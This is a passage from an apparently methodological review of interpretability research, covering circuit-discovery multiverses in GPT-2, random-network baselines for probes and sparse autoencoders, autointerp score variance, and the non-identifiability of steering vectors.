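Mahale applied the design to the circuit in GPT-2 small for the story task, where the model predicts who receives something. The preregistered plan crossed seven choices: the objective used to score connections, how to disable a connection, how to alter the prompts, the metric for judging a circuit, the threshold for accepting one, the prompt template, and the random seed, which selects the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven objectives crashed on every run, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 produced a result.

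A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind that a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The statement gave the part of the network where the circuit mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it touches (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there were nine possibilities. Mahale measured disagreement by the flip rate, the probability that two different combinations give different statements:

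flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where *n* is the number of combinations that give a particular statement and *N* is 7,561. The flip rate was 0.732. Nine equally common statements would give 0.889, so this is much closer to complete disagreement than to agreement. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41% of combinations, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28%. Even when Mahale dropped the size of the circuit from the statement, 57% of pairs disagreed about the layers.

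Of the single choices, fixing the metric reduced the flip rate the most, to 0.594. Fixing the method of disabling connections reduced it to 0.701, and fixing the seed reduced it only to 0.731. Using the same prompts would therefore have only slightly reduced how often two analysts disagreed.

That last result is slightly weaker than it looks. If every combination gave a statement at random, fixing any one choice would also leave the flip rate unchanged, even though each choice affected the outcome. Circuit size is better evidence. The method of disabling connections and the way of altering prompts together explained 79% of the variance in (log) size. Most of any influence from the seed would be in the unexplained remainder, only 11.5%. The exact connections can still change with the sample, as they did in the bootstrap circuits of Méloux and colleagues, without changing such a coarse statement.

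The 73% also depends on how many options of each kind are in the grid and which of them survive, so it is not the probability that two real auditors would disagree. The comprehensiveness metric kept nearly all its combinations while the sufficiency metric lost 78%, so comprehensiveness supplied 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%. The study covers only one model and one task. Mahale had registered a repeat on Pythia 160M but had not yet run it.

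### When random circuits look more stable

To find out how much agreement to expect by chance, Mahale built 1,000 random multiverses, replacing each circuit with the same number of connections drawn at random from the network. The random circuits had an overall flip rate of 0.677, lower than the 0.732 for the discovered ones, so an analyst ranking by stability would have preferred the random circuits.

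This happens because GPT-2 small has only 156 components, and a random set of 1,000 or more connections touches all of them. Every such set therefore leads to the same statement, whatever the task. The table below shows the flip rate among circuits of the same size.

| Connections in the circuit | Combinations | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
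| 50 | 519 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 199 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 312 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

When Mahale compared only pairs of the same size, the order reversed and discovered circuits looked more stable, with a flip rate of 0.275 against 0.423 for random ones. The discovered circuits therefore carry information. But these rates are averages across sizes, and just over half of the pairs come from circuits with 10 connections. From 500 to 2,000 connections, random circuits still look more stable, because their statement is almost or completely fixed in advance.

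Some of the agreement among discovered circuits is equally uninformative, because at 5,000 and 10,000 connections every circuit, discovered or random, leads to the same statement. These two sizes account for over a third of the combinations. Excluding them raises the same-size flip rate from 0.27 to 0.45 for discovered circuits and from 0.42 to 0.70 for random ones. The higher figures are a fairer measure of disagreement because they cover only the sizes at which discovered circuits could disagree.

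The smallest circuits gave the right answer only 51% of the time, about as often as guessing between the two names in the story. A competent auditor would probably reject them before comparing them with anything. But excluding them doesn't fix the method, because the discovered circuits with 20 to 2,000 connections still disagree in 46% of same-size pairs.

Mahale proposes that a statement should be fit to file only if enough of the combinations support it, at least 80% under the most lenient version. Only 41% supported the most common statement here. But the rule has the same loophole as ranking by stability. For example, "The circuit touches components throughout the network" would get 100% support from random circuits with 1,000 connections. An auditor could close it by also requiring that random circuits of the same size rarely support the statement.

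### Scores for feature descriptions

The tools for evaluating extracted signals also have settings. In autointerp scoring for SAEs, for instance, one language model describes each feature from examples and another tests the description. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four parts of this process: the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description and the wording of the description. They also compared three SAE designs.

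They used four scores. *Simulation* measures how well the description predicts the strength of the feature's activations. *Detection* tests whether the description separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. *Fuzzing* tests whether it identifies the right words within a text. *Purity* measures whether the strongest activations all fit the concept. For Pythia 160M, the variance divided as follows:

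| Score | Text collection | Draw of examples | Describing model | Wording | SAE design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |

On the larger Apertus 8B, SAE design reached 15% for detection and at most 3% for the other scores. If two papers report different scores for two SAE designs, the difference may therefore come mostly from the evaluation rather than the designs.

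The average score can stay steady while the highest-scoring features change almost entirely. Across five draws on Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, but the top ten features from any two draws had, on average, fewer than one feature in common. A researcher who picked the ten most interpretable features for a steering experiment would therefore have picked almost entirely different ones from another draw. Ties may explain part of this, because each detection score comes from about 20 yes-or-no judgements, so many features get the same score and their order is arbitrary.

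The average simulation score varied widely across the five draws, from −0.12 to 0.52. With 239 features, sampling different examples for each feature should change the average by only about 0.02. The five draws also ranked in exactly the same order for Apertus. Something must have shifted the scores of most features together, perhaps the texts used for testing, which van der Ben and colleagues suspect caused the noise. For one feature, the descriptions from all five draws were nearly identical and referred to algebraic equations, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

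A shift that affects every feature largely cancels when a researcher tests two SAEs on the same draw, so it matters less within a single study than between papers, where it would not cancel. It also can't explain the unstable rankings. The top ten features by simulation score overlapped no more than chance between draws, and adding the same amount to every score would leave their order unchanged.

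### Heatmaps of chest X-rays

The choice of attribution method can also reverse a comparison between networks. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays. They first kept most of each network fixed, then trained more of its layers. At both stages, they used two attribution methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, to produce heatmaps of the areas that contributed most to the prediction. They compared the heatmaps from the two stages only for the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

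In the following table, overlap is the Jaccard index of the highlighted areas, and correlation compares the full heatmaps.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

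Elangovan and Ting treat overlap as the main measure of stability. By that measure, InceptionV3 is the most stable network with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. They conclude that a claim about the stability of explanations has to name the attribution method.

A claim about stability also has to specify the measure. ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap with both methods but the highest correlation with both. This may be because some heatmaps highlight most of the image, which produces a high overlap even if the peaks move. The overlap isn't corrected for chance, so the table can't rule this out.

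High stability may not be desirable here. The networks changed between the two stages, so a changed heatmap may correctly show that a network has started to use a different part of the image. Elangovan and Ting acknowledge that they measured consistency and not correctness, which would require comparing the heatmaps with something like radiologists' annotations.

### Disagreement that is not error

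Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad object that many multiverses include options that aren't equally good. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (2021), they distinguish choices whose options are equivalent, choices with a better option, and choices where it's unclear whether one option is better. Only the first kind clearly belongs in a multiverse, and the third should go in one presented as exploratory. If an analysis involves five choices with two options each, and one option is better every time, only 1 of the 32 combinations is fully justified, and the other 31 can hide a real effect.

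*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) revisits three well-known multiverses from social science and keeps only analyses that fit an explicit set of causal assumptions. One result still looked fragile. In another case, the instability came from analyses that the assumptions did not support, and in the third, this restriction reversed the verdict of fragility.

Options can also be equally good but measure different things. In Mahale's grid, sufficiency measures whether the circuit can do the task alone, while comprehensiveness measures how much performance the network loses without it. If the network has a backup, a circuit can be sufficient even though removing it does little damage. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that such criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

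*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) has a useful procedure for telling whether two methods disagree or answer different questions. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same units, and then that they use the same baseline and define importance in the same way. The analyst then compares each method with a slower, more exact version of itself to measure approximation error. Only disagreement that remains after these checks counts as substantive. If the methods answer different questions, researchers can run a separate multiverse analysis for each, as *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) does for two kinds of regression.

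The objection explains some of Mahale's result but probably not most of it. With the metric fixed, 59% of pairs still disagreed. The ways of disabling a connection also measure somewhat different things, but fixing the method alone lowered the disagreement rate by only three points. Mahale doesn't report the flip rate with both fixed, which would be the better test. None of these analyses alone can support the claim "this behaviour depends on early layers" in a filing that doesn't name the metric or the intervention.

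Another objection is that two circuits can look different but do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated text from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but connections found only with one group of words also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests did detect real differences in small networks that used two different rules for the same kind of prompt.

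Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits don't behave alike. Two circuits were both right or both wrong 60% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected from their accuracies, was only 0.015. This would be strong evidence if all the circuits were tested on the same prompts. However, kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were right 95% of the time. Circuits that good should often fail on the same few hard prompts. If circuits from different seeds were tested on different prompts, kappa would be close to zero even for identical circuits.

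Makou and colleagues used a more direct test, running each circuit on the inputs used to find the others. They also found that measured accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of a selected component instead of only the selected connections. An analyst who kept them all could conclude that two circuits work equally well when most of the measured accuracy comes from the extra connections.

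### What agreement between methods is worth

Comparing different methods can reveal errors that splitting the data can't. In the earlier example of an error shared by both halves, a pipeline with unlimited data produced scores that agreed perfectly across the halves but correlated with the truth at only 0.71. Suppose a second pipeline scores the same attention heads and has an error of the same size. If the two errors are unrelated, the pipelines' scores correlate at only 0.5, which exposes the problem, but if the errors are the same, the scores correlate at 1 and the comparison misses it.

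The value of agreement therefore depends on how differently the methods can fail. All the objectives in Mahale's study used gradient-based approximations from one software library, so perfect agreement would not have ruled out an error in the approximation. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ also both rely on gradients. Some pairs of methods must agree mathematically. A heavily penalised logistic probe points along the difference of the class means, so its agreement with a mean-difference steering vector adds no evidence that either direction is the right one.

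Analysts can sometimes test whether results agree because of a shared source by replacing that source. When van der Ben and colleagues reworded feature descriptions, most scores hardly changed, but Gemini Flash had both written the new wordings and scored them. They repeated the test on Pythia with wordings from GPT-4o mini. The intraclass correlation stayed high for detection (0.82 before and 0.87 after) and for simulation (0.86 and 0.80), so those two scores seem robust to wording. For purity, it fell from 0.65 to 0.46. The confidence intervals overlap, but some of the original agreement on purity may have come from using one model for both writing and scoring.

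## Comparison with random networks and random components

An analyst can expose some of the errors that repeated runs share by running the pipeline on something that has learned nothing, such as a network with random weights. Suppose a probe detects sentiment with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. If the same kind of probe reaches 79% on a random network, the 80% is weak evidence of a learned signal. A score is evidence of a learned signal only to the extent that it exceeds the score the pipeline gets when there is no such signal.

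There are several ways to remove the learned signal, and each rules out a different explanation of a high score.

| Baseline | What it removes | What a score well above it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled labels | The link between activations and labels | The probe is flexible enough to fit any labels |
| Random network weights | Everything the network learned | The inputs and the architecture produce the score by themselves |
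| Frozen random parts in the extraction tool | What the tool learned in those parts | The tool scores as well without that learning |
| Random sets of the same size | The choice of members | Any set that large scores as well |

Mahale's random circuits were a baseline of the last kind.

A pipeline can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (Amirtha Varshini, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2026) studies SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules by choosing a sequence of chemical reactions. Linear probes were trained on the network's activations to predict 11 properties of 32,054 molecules. The probes perfectly separated molecules with halogens from those without, and explained 99.6% of the variance in molecular size. The classification probes fell to chance when the labels were shuffled, so the probes were not just fitting arbitrary labels.

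The researchers then probed an untrained network with the same architecture. For every property, its score was either higher than the trained network's or within 0.036 of it. For drug-likeness, the probe explained 58.1% of the variance in the untrained network and 58.6% in the trained one. This makes sense because the network's input is a molecule's structure, and standard chemistry software can compute all 11 properties from that. Only the trained network generates high-scoring molecules, so it did learn something from training, but these probes could not detect it.

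### A statistical test against random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain voxels that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They cite plausible-looking results from random networks for attribution maps, probes, SAEs and circuits, and propose a test that works for any of these. The analyst runs the pipeline on the trained network and on *B* random versions of it, scores each result in the same way and computes

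p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small number can give a significant result.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to probes, using 100 random networks each time. In BERT, an early language model from Google, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer. But the test could not distinguish them from probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. At the usual 0.05 level, this means at least five of the 100 random networks matched or beat the trained one. BERT's lead over the random networks was larger in the later layers, so a larger study might find a difference there.

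Probes for parts of speech did better, but only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech. Much of it is already in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the network's input, and random layers preserve it.

The third experiment used Pythia 160M and tested whether a probe could predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. The baseline randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and after passing through all the random layers they still explained about 38%. The trained network's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. This baseline isolates what the layers add, but it does not show how much geography the network learned in total, because the embeddings are also trained.

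An analyst who tests many layers without correcting for the number of tests can get false positives, as in the salmon study. With 12 layers, the simplest correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. The smallest possible p-value with 100 random networks is about 0.0099, so the analyst would need at least 239 networks to meet that threshold.

The type of randomisation also affects which claims a baseline can test. Méloux and colleagues suggest randomly rotating the activations as an alternative to random weights that takes less compute. A rotation preserves all the distances and angles between activations, so a linear probe with an L2 penalty performs exactly as well on the rotated activations as on the originals. This baseline therefore cannot test such a probe at the same layer. It can test claims about single neurons, because a rotation mixes the neurons.

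### Explanations as statistical estimates

Méloux and colleagues consider beating a random network a very low bar. They want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate of an unknown quantity, with a stated uncertainty and explicit alternatives. A researcher would first specify the questions the explanation must answer about the network, the set of candidate explanations, and a measure of error. The best explanation is the candidate with the lowest average error over the questions. If several candidates tie, the researcher should report all of them.

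They illustrate ties with a tiny network. The input *X* is 0 or 1, two components *A* and *B* each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit with only *A*, with *B* set to 0, always gives the right output, as does a circuit with only *B* or with both. Preferring smaller circuits still leaves *A* and *B* tied.

Neither repeated runs nor a random baseline would reveal the tie. A search that happens to try *A* first would return *A* on both halves of the data, and *A* would easily beat a random network. A richer set of tests breaks the tie. If a researcher forces *A* to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only *B* predicts 0. The same test on *B* rules out the circuit with only *A*, which leaves the circuit with both.

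That works because the network has two known components. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. Their framework also lets researchers choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer, although they would have to state that choice openly.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-weights baseline to SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each:

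- the model's actual weights before any training
- random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same kind of random weights, but with the trained embeddings kept

As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so its activations had no connection to the text.

They then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models. The trained and random versions' reconstruction measures were also mostly closer to each other than to the control's.

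The features themselves did differ. One feature from a random network was active on the word "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". It tracked a token, whatever the token meant, and such a feature is easy to describe. To measure this, Heap and colleagues computed how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *i* in the examples that activate it most. A feature that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0. One that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3, using base-2 logarithms.

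The average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones. High entropy alone does not indicate a good feature, because the features from the noise control had it too. The trained network differed in that some of its features had both high entropy and accurate descriptions. An analyst who wants evidence of learned features should therefore look for that combination, which the average description score does not show.

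### When a high baseline is not a failure

One reply to these results is that random networks preserve much of the structure in their inputs, and that a method which finds this structure is working correctly. Heap and colleagues take the reply seriously and give a simple argument for it. Suppose each input *x* is a combination of a few features, with strengths *z* (mostly zero) and directions *D*, plus a little noise:

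x = Dz + noise

A random layer that multiplies *x* by a matrix *W* produces

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The random layer changes the directions of the features but not their strengths *z*, so an SAE can find the same features after the layer as before it. If the features are easy to describe in the input, they will also be easy to describe in the output.

But random networks may also create structure. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network with one hidden layer, an SAE could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely as when the input had real features. The architecture therefore seems to make activations look sparse regardless of the input, and features that an SAE finds in such activations are artefacts of the architecture. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results on language models.

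The reply is right about preserved structure, but it supports only some claims. A chemist can use the probe to read molecular size from SynFlowNet's activations, since the information is there, but cannot cite the probe as evidence that the network learned about molecular size. A match with the baseline also does not show that the trained network does not use this information, because a network may depend heavily on information its inputs already contain.

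The random-network baseline also depends on the subject matter. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier chess study in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that useful concepts in language, such as a rare word, tend to be sparse in the input, while useful concepts in chess need not be. Tests of learned features give a much clearer comparison between trained and random networks when they use a property that is hard to read from the raw input.

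### Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. They first used synthetic activations with planted features to check whether an SAE that reconstructs well has found the right directions. The activations had 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time. Each SAE had the correct number of features and sparsity.

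When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. In this setup, the most frequent 8% of features accounted for about 55% of all activations, so an SAE could explain most of the variance without finding the less frequent features.

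Unequal frequencies are only part of the explanation. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while still explaining about 67% of the variance.

The ranking of the designs is less certain. On SynthSAEBench, Korznikov and colleagues again found that TopK recovered the features best and Matryoshka worst, but the paper that introduced the benchmark had found Matryoshka generally the best. The two teams trained their SAEs with different settings, which evidently matter a great deal.

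For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They compared normal SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to activate each feature.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point.
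- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what activates each feature, and training sets only the activation thresholds and the directions.

In the paper's headline comparison, the restricted SAEs nearly match the normal ones on how well a language model can describe their features (0.87 against 0.90), single-feature probing (0.69 against 0.72) and fact editing (0.73 against 0.72). However, these figures don't all come from the same restricted SAE. The following results are for the BatchTopK design, averaged over three seeds.

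| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder comes closest to the normal SAE on probing but is the worst at editing. Its probing score is unsurprising because probing uses only the encoder, a weakness that Chanin's benchmark audit also found. The soft-frozen decoder matches the normal SAE on editing but scores lower than the frozen decoder on probing.

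The editing score, which comes from RAVEL, also needs its own baseline. It averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One of the restricted SAEs for Llama 3 8B confirms this. It failed to train, explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on probing, but it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the normal SAE. The frozen decoder in the table exceeds 0.5 by only about a quarter as much as the normal SAE does.

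The soft-frozen decoder's editing score is well above 0.5, so that match is real. But its directions can become less random during training. A direction that starts perpendicular to a true feature can turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start is almost never within reach of an exact match, but the decoder can still do considerable partial learning.

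They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, under which a direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a cosine of at most 0.31 with it. Editing fell only to 0.681, compared with 0.562 when the directions had the same kind of random start and could not move. A small amount of learning in the directions therefore recovers most of the lost editing ability, and the comparison between soft-frozen and normal SAEs understates how much learning matters.

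Across three model layers, two SAE designs and five restricted versions, the normal SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds, some real differences probably went undetected. The normal SAEs therefore learn something useful, but the margins are small enough that a good score alone is weak evidence of it. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train the three restricted versions and report the gap on each metric.

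### Agreement between dictionaries that learned nothing

Korznikov and colleagues did not test split-half agreement for the frozen decoder, but it can be deduced. If an analyst trains one frozen-decoder SAE on each half of the data, using the same random start for both, the two dictionaries will be identical because the directions never change. Their agreement will be perfect even though the directions contain nothing learned from either half. An analyst who ranked SAEs by this agreement would therefore put the frozen decoder first.

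The deduction is exact only for the frozen decoder. In the soft-frozen version, both copies of a direction stay close to the same starting point. If each copy ends at the limit of 0.8 cosine similarity to that point, and their changes from it are unrelated, the copies' cosine similarity to each other is about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, far above the chance level.

Normal SAEs may also be affected by their random start. Korznikov and colleagues examined one in which most directions were still close to their starting values after 5% of training. By then the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. An analyst who compares SAEs across data halves should therefore also use a different seed for each half, because a shared start could make the SAEs agree.

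Even when the seeds differ, agreement has to be compared with chance. Amirtha Varshini and colleagues trained SAEs with 1,024 features on SynFlowNet's 256-dimensional activations and matched each feature with the most similar one from another seed. The average cosine was 0.237, compared with the 0.214 they measured for random dictionaries, so the matched features were only slightly more similar than chance. A cosine of 0.237 would be high for a single pair of random directions, but the best of 1,024 random candidates will have a cosine of about 0.2.

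A few features did recur, too few to show in the average. About 2.7% (roughly 28 features) had a match above 0.5 and 1% (roughly 10) had one above 0.7, while no random pair reached either level. Reconstruction error was nearly the same for every seed, so the SAEs were stable by that measure even though their feature matches were close to random. Some features looked convincing in a single run, such as separate detectors for iodine, chlorine, bromine and fluorine. The researchers have not checked whether an SAE trained on the untrained network would also find them.

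Analysts can also test stability itself against random networks, by computing split-half agreement on the trained network and on each random one. This would catch a pipeline that always returns the 100 connections with the largest weights, which earlier selection rules let through. On any given network, trained or random, that pipeline returns the same connections for both halves of the data, so its p-value is 1. The test would not catch a repeatable error that depends on something the network learned. If training made a network encode word frequency, a probe that mistakes frequency for part of speech could still be more stable on the trained network than on random ones.

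### A reliable measurement that was mostly background

Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, combine split-half reliability, a baseline and a controlled intervention in one study. An attention head's output at each position is a weighted average of value vectors, which carry information from that position and earlier ones. Some of the output points along the position's own value vector. A recent proposal removes this part from every head, on the idea that it is redundant:

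new output = y − g(y·v)v

where *y* is the head's output, *v* is the position's own value vector scaled to length 1, and *g* sets how much to remove. The natural evidence for redundancy is a high cosine similarity between *y* and *v*.

Basavaraj and Kumar first checked whether the measurements were repeatable. On two sets of 64 documents, they measured every head's average cosine and how much the model's prediction error changed when they removed the component from that head alone. The cosines had a split-half reliability above 0.99 in GPT-2, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. The effects of removal were much noisier, with reliabilities of 0.80, 0.42 and 0.53, respectively.

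The second check compares the cosine with a baseline, which is the cosine between the same output and the value vector of a random earlier position. In GPT-2, the average cosine was 0.483 and the baseline was 0.299, so more than 60% of the apparent alignment was background unrelated to the position's own value. Across nine models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the background share was between 48% and 63%. Split-half reliability did not reveal this background, and it could not have helped the researchers choose between the raw cosine and the excess over the baseline, because both were almost perfectly reliable.

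The excess was positive in all nine models, between 0.14 and 0.21, so part of the alignment remained. Its share of the cosine depends on the setup. In GPT-2 it was 24% with texts of 64 tokens and 41% with texts of 1,024 tokens, so a reported share is hard to interpret without the text length.

Neither the raw cosine nor the excess reliably identified the heads whose removal matters most. The raw cosine had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the effect of removal in GPT-2 but about zero in Pythia 410M. The excess did better in Pythia 410M, at 0.25, but its correlation was −0.12 in the larger Pythia 2.8B. Noise can't fully explain these failures, since the effect of removal had a reliability of 0.63 in Pythia 2.8B.

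The third check tests whether the benefit depends on which direction is removed. Basavaraj and Kumar trained 24 small language models from scratch, with three versions for each of eight seeds: a normal model, one that could learn to remove each position's own value direction, and one that could learn to remove a fixed random direction from each head. The three versions for each seed shared the same starting weights and training data. Removing the own-value direction lowered the prediction loss by 0.0029 (p = 0.0023), while removing a random direction made no detectable difference. Compared directly, removing the own-value direction also gave a lower loss than removing a random one (p = 0.0018).

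The random-direction control therefore doesn't account for the benefit, but the benefit is tiny and applies to models trained with the component removed. It doesn't show that removing the component from a finished model is safe. The control was also imperfect because the random direction stayed the same for every token, while the own-value direction changes from token to token. The benefit might come from removing any direction that depends on the text. Basavaraj and Kumar suggest testing this by removing an earlier token's value direction instead.

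## Interventions and predictions on new data

A result can beat every random baseline and still be wrong about what the network does. Two further tests compare it with evidence from outside the pipeline. In an intervention, researchers change the extracted signal inside the network and check whether the network's behaviour changes as the result implies. In a prediction test, they use the result to predict outcomes on a different kind of data from the kind it came from.

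### Which kinds of shrinkage the tests expose

Suppose a pipeline estimates every attention head's effect on a task. A researcher removes the heads one at a time on a large set of new prompts and measures the actual effects. The correlation between the estimates and the measured effects shows whether the pipeline ranks the heads correctly. The slope of the line that predicts the measured effects from the estimates shows whether the estimated sizes are right. A slope of 1 means that heads whose estimates differ by 5 points also differ by 5 points in measured effect, on average.

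In the earlier model, signal and noise both have variance 1, and the pipeline multiplies its scores by *c*. The estimates then have covariance *c* with the true effects and variance 2c², so the slope is 1/(2c).

| Pipeline | Correlation between halves | Correlation with measured effects | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw scores | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Scores × 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Scores × 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 5 |
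| Fixed pattern (k = 0.9) | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Unlike the correlations, the slope distinguishes the first three pipelines. It is 0.5 for the raw scores, because noise exaggerates the differences between heads. It is 1 for the pipeline that halves its scores, since halving minimises the squared error, and 5 for the pipeline that shrinks them far too much. The fixed pattern can be identified by its low correlation with the measured effects.

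Steering tests are less sensitive to a vector's length, because the researcher chooses the steering strength. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that doubling a vector and halving the strength gives the same output. A vector whose only fault is its short length will therefore pass if the researcher rescales it or tunes the strength. Steering can show that a direction has no effect, as with the unpenalised probe of Emneby and colleagues. The researcher should compare the vector's effect with that of a random vector of the same length, because steering strongly enough in almost any direction will change the output somehow.

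### Different directions with the same effect

Suppose an activation has two dimensions and a behaviour depends only on the first. The vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) then have the same effect on the behaviour, although their cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. One pipeline could return the first vector and another the second, each with near-perfect split-half agreement, and steering would give no reason to prefer either.

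Venkatesh and Kurapath make the general argument. A small push *v* changes the network's outputs by about *Jv*, where the matrix *J* holds the rate at which each output responds to each dimension of the activation. If some direction *u* has no effect, so that *Ju* = 0, then

J(v + u) = Jv

and adding any multiple of *u* to *v* gives another vector with the same effect.

In a real network, there may be no direction with exactly zero effect, because a language model has tens of thousands of outputs but only a few thousand dimensions per layer, and *J* changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that Llama's activations vary in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But they used 200 prompts, which can show variation in at most 199 directions, and a direction in which activations hardly vary may still affect the output when someone pushes along it. They acknowledge that they haven't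 verified that the directions with little variation are the same as the directions with no effect.

Their main experiment compared two ways of building vectors for five traits, such as formality and sentiment, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. One vector was the difference between average activations over 50 pairs of prompts, and the other was the first principal component of the activations for the same pairs. They steered with each vector, scored the trait in the resulting text with a separate classifier, and compared the scores using Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. They counted any value below 0.2 as negligible.

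The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but *d* was below 0.2 for eight of the ten model-trait combinations and at most 0.25 for the other two. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and *d* was 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath call the two effects statistically equivalent.

These results are less convincing than they look, because *d* would also be small if neither vector changed the trait much. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the method could equally have returned the opposite vector, with roughly the opposite effect. If the vectors steered strongly and nobody had chosen the signs by their effects, about half of the ten pairs should have pushed the trait in opposite directions and produced a large *d*. No pair had a large *d*, which suggests that many of the effects were weak.

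A second test added a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector. The trait scores again hardly changed, but the added vector still affected the network's next-token scores. When it was as long as the steering vector, it moved those scores between 54% and 105% as far as the steering vector had.

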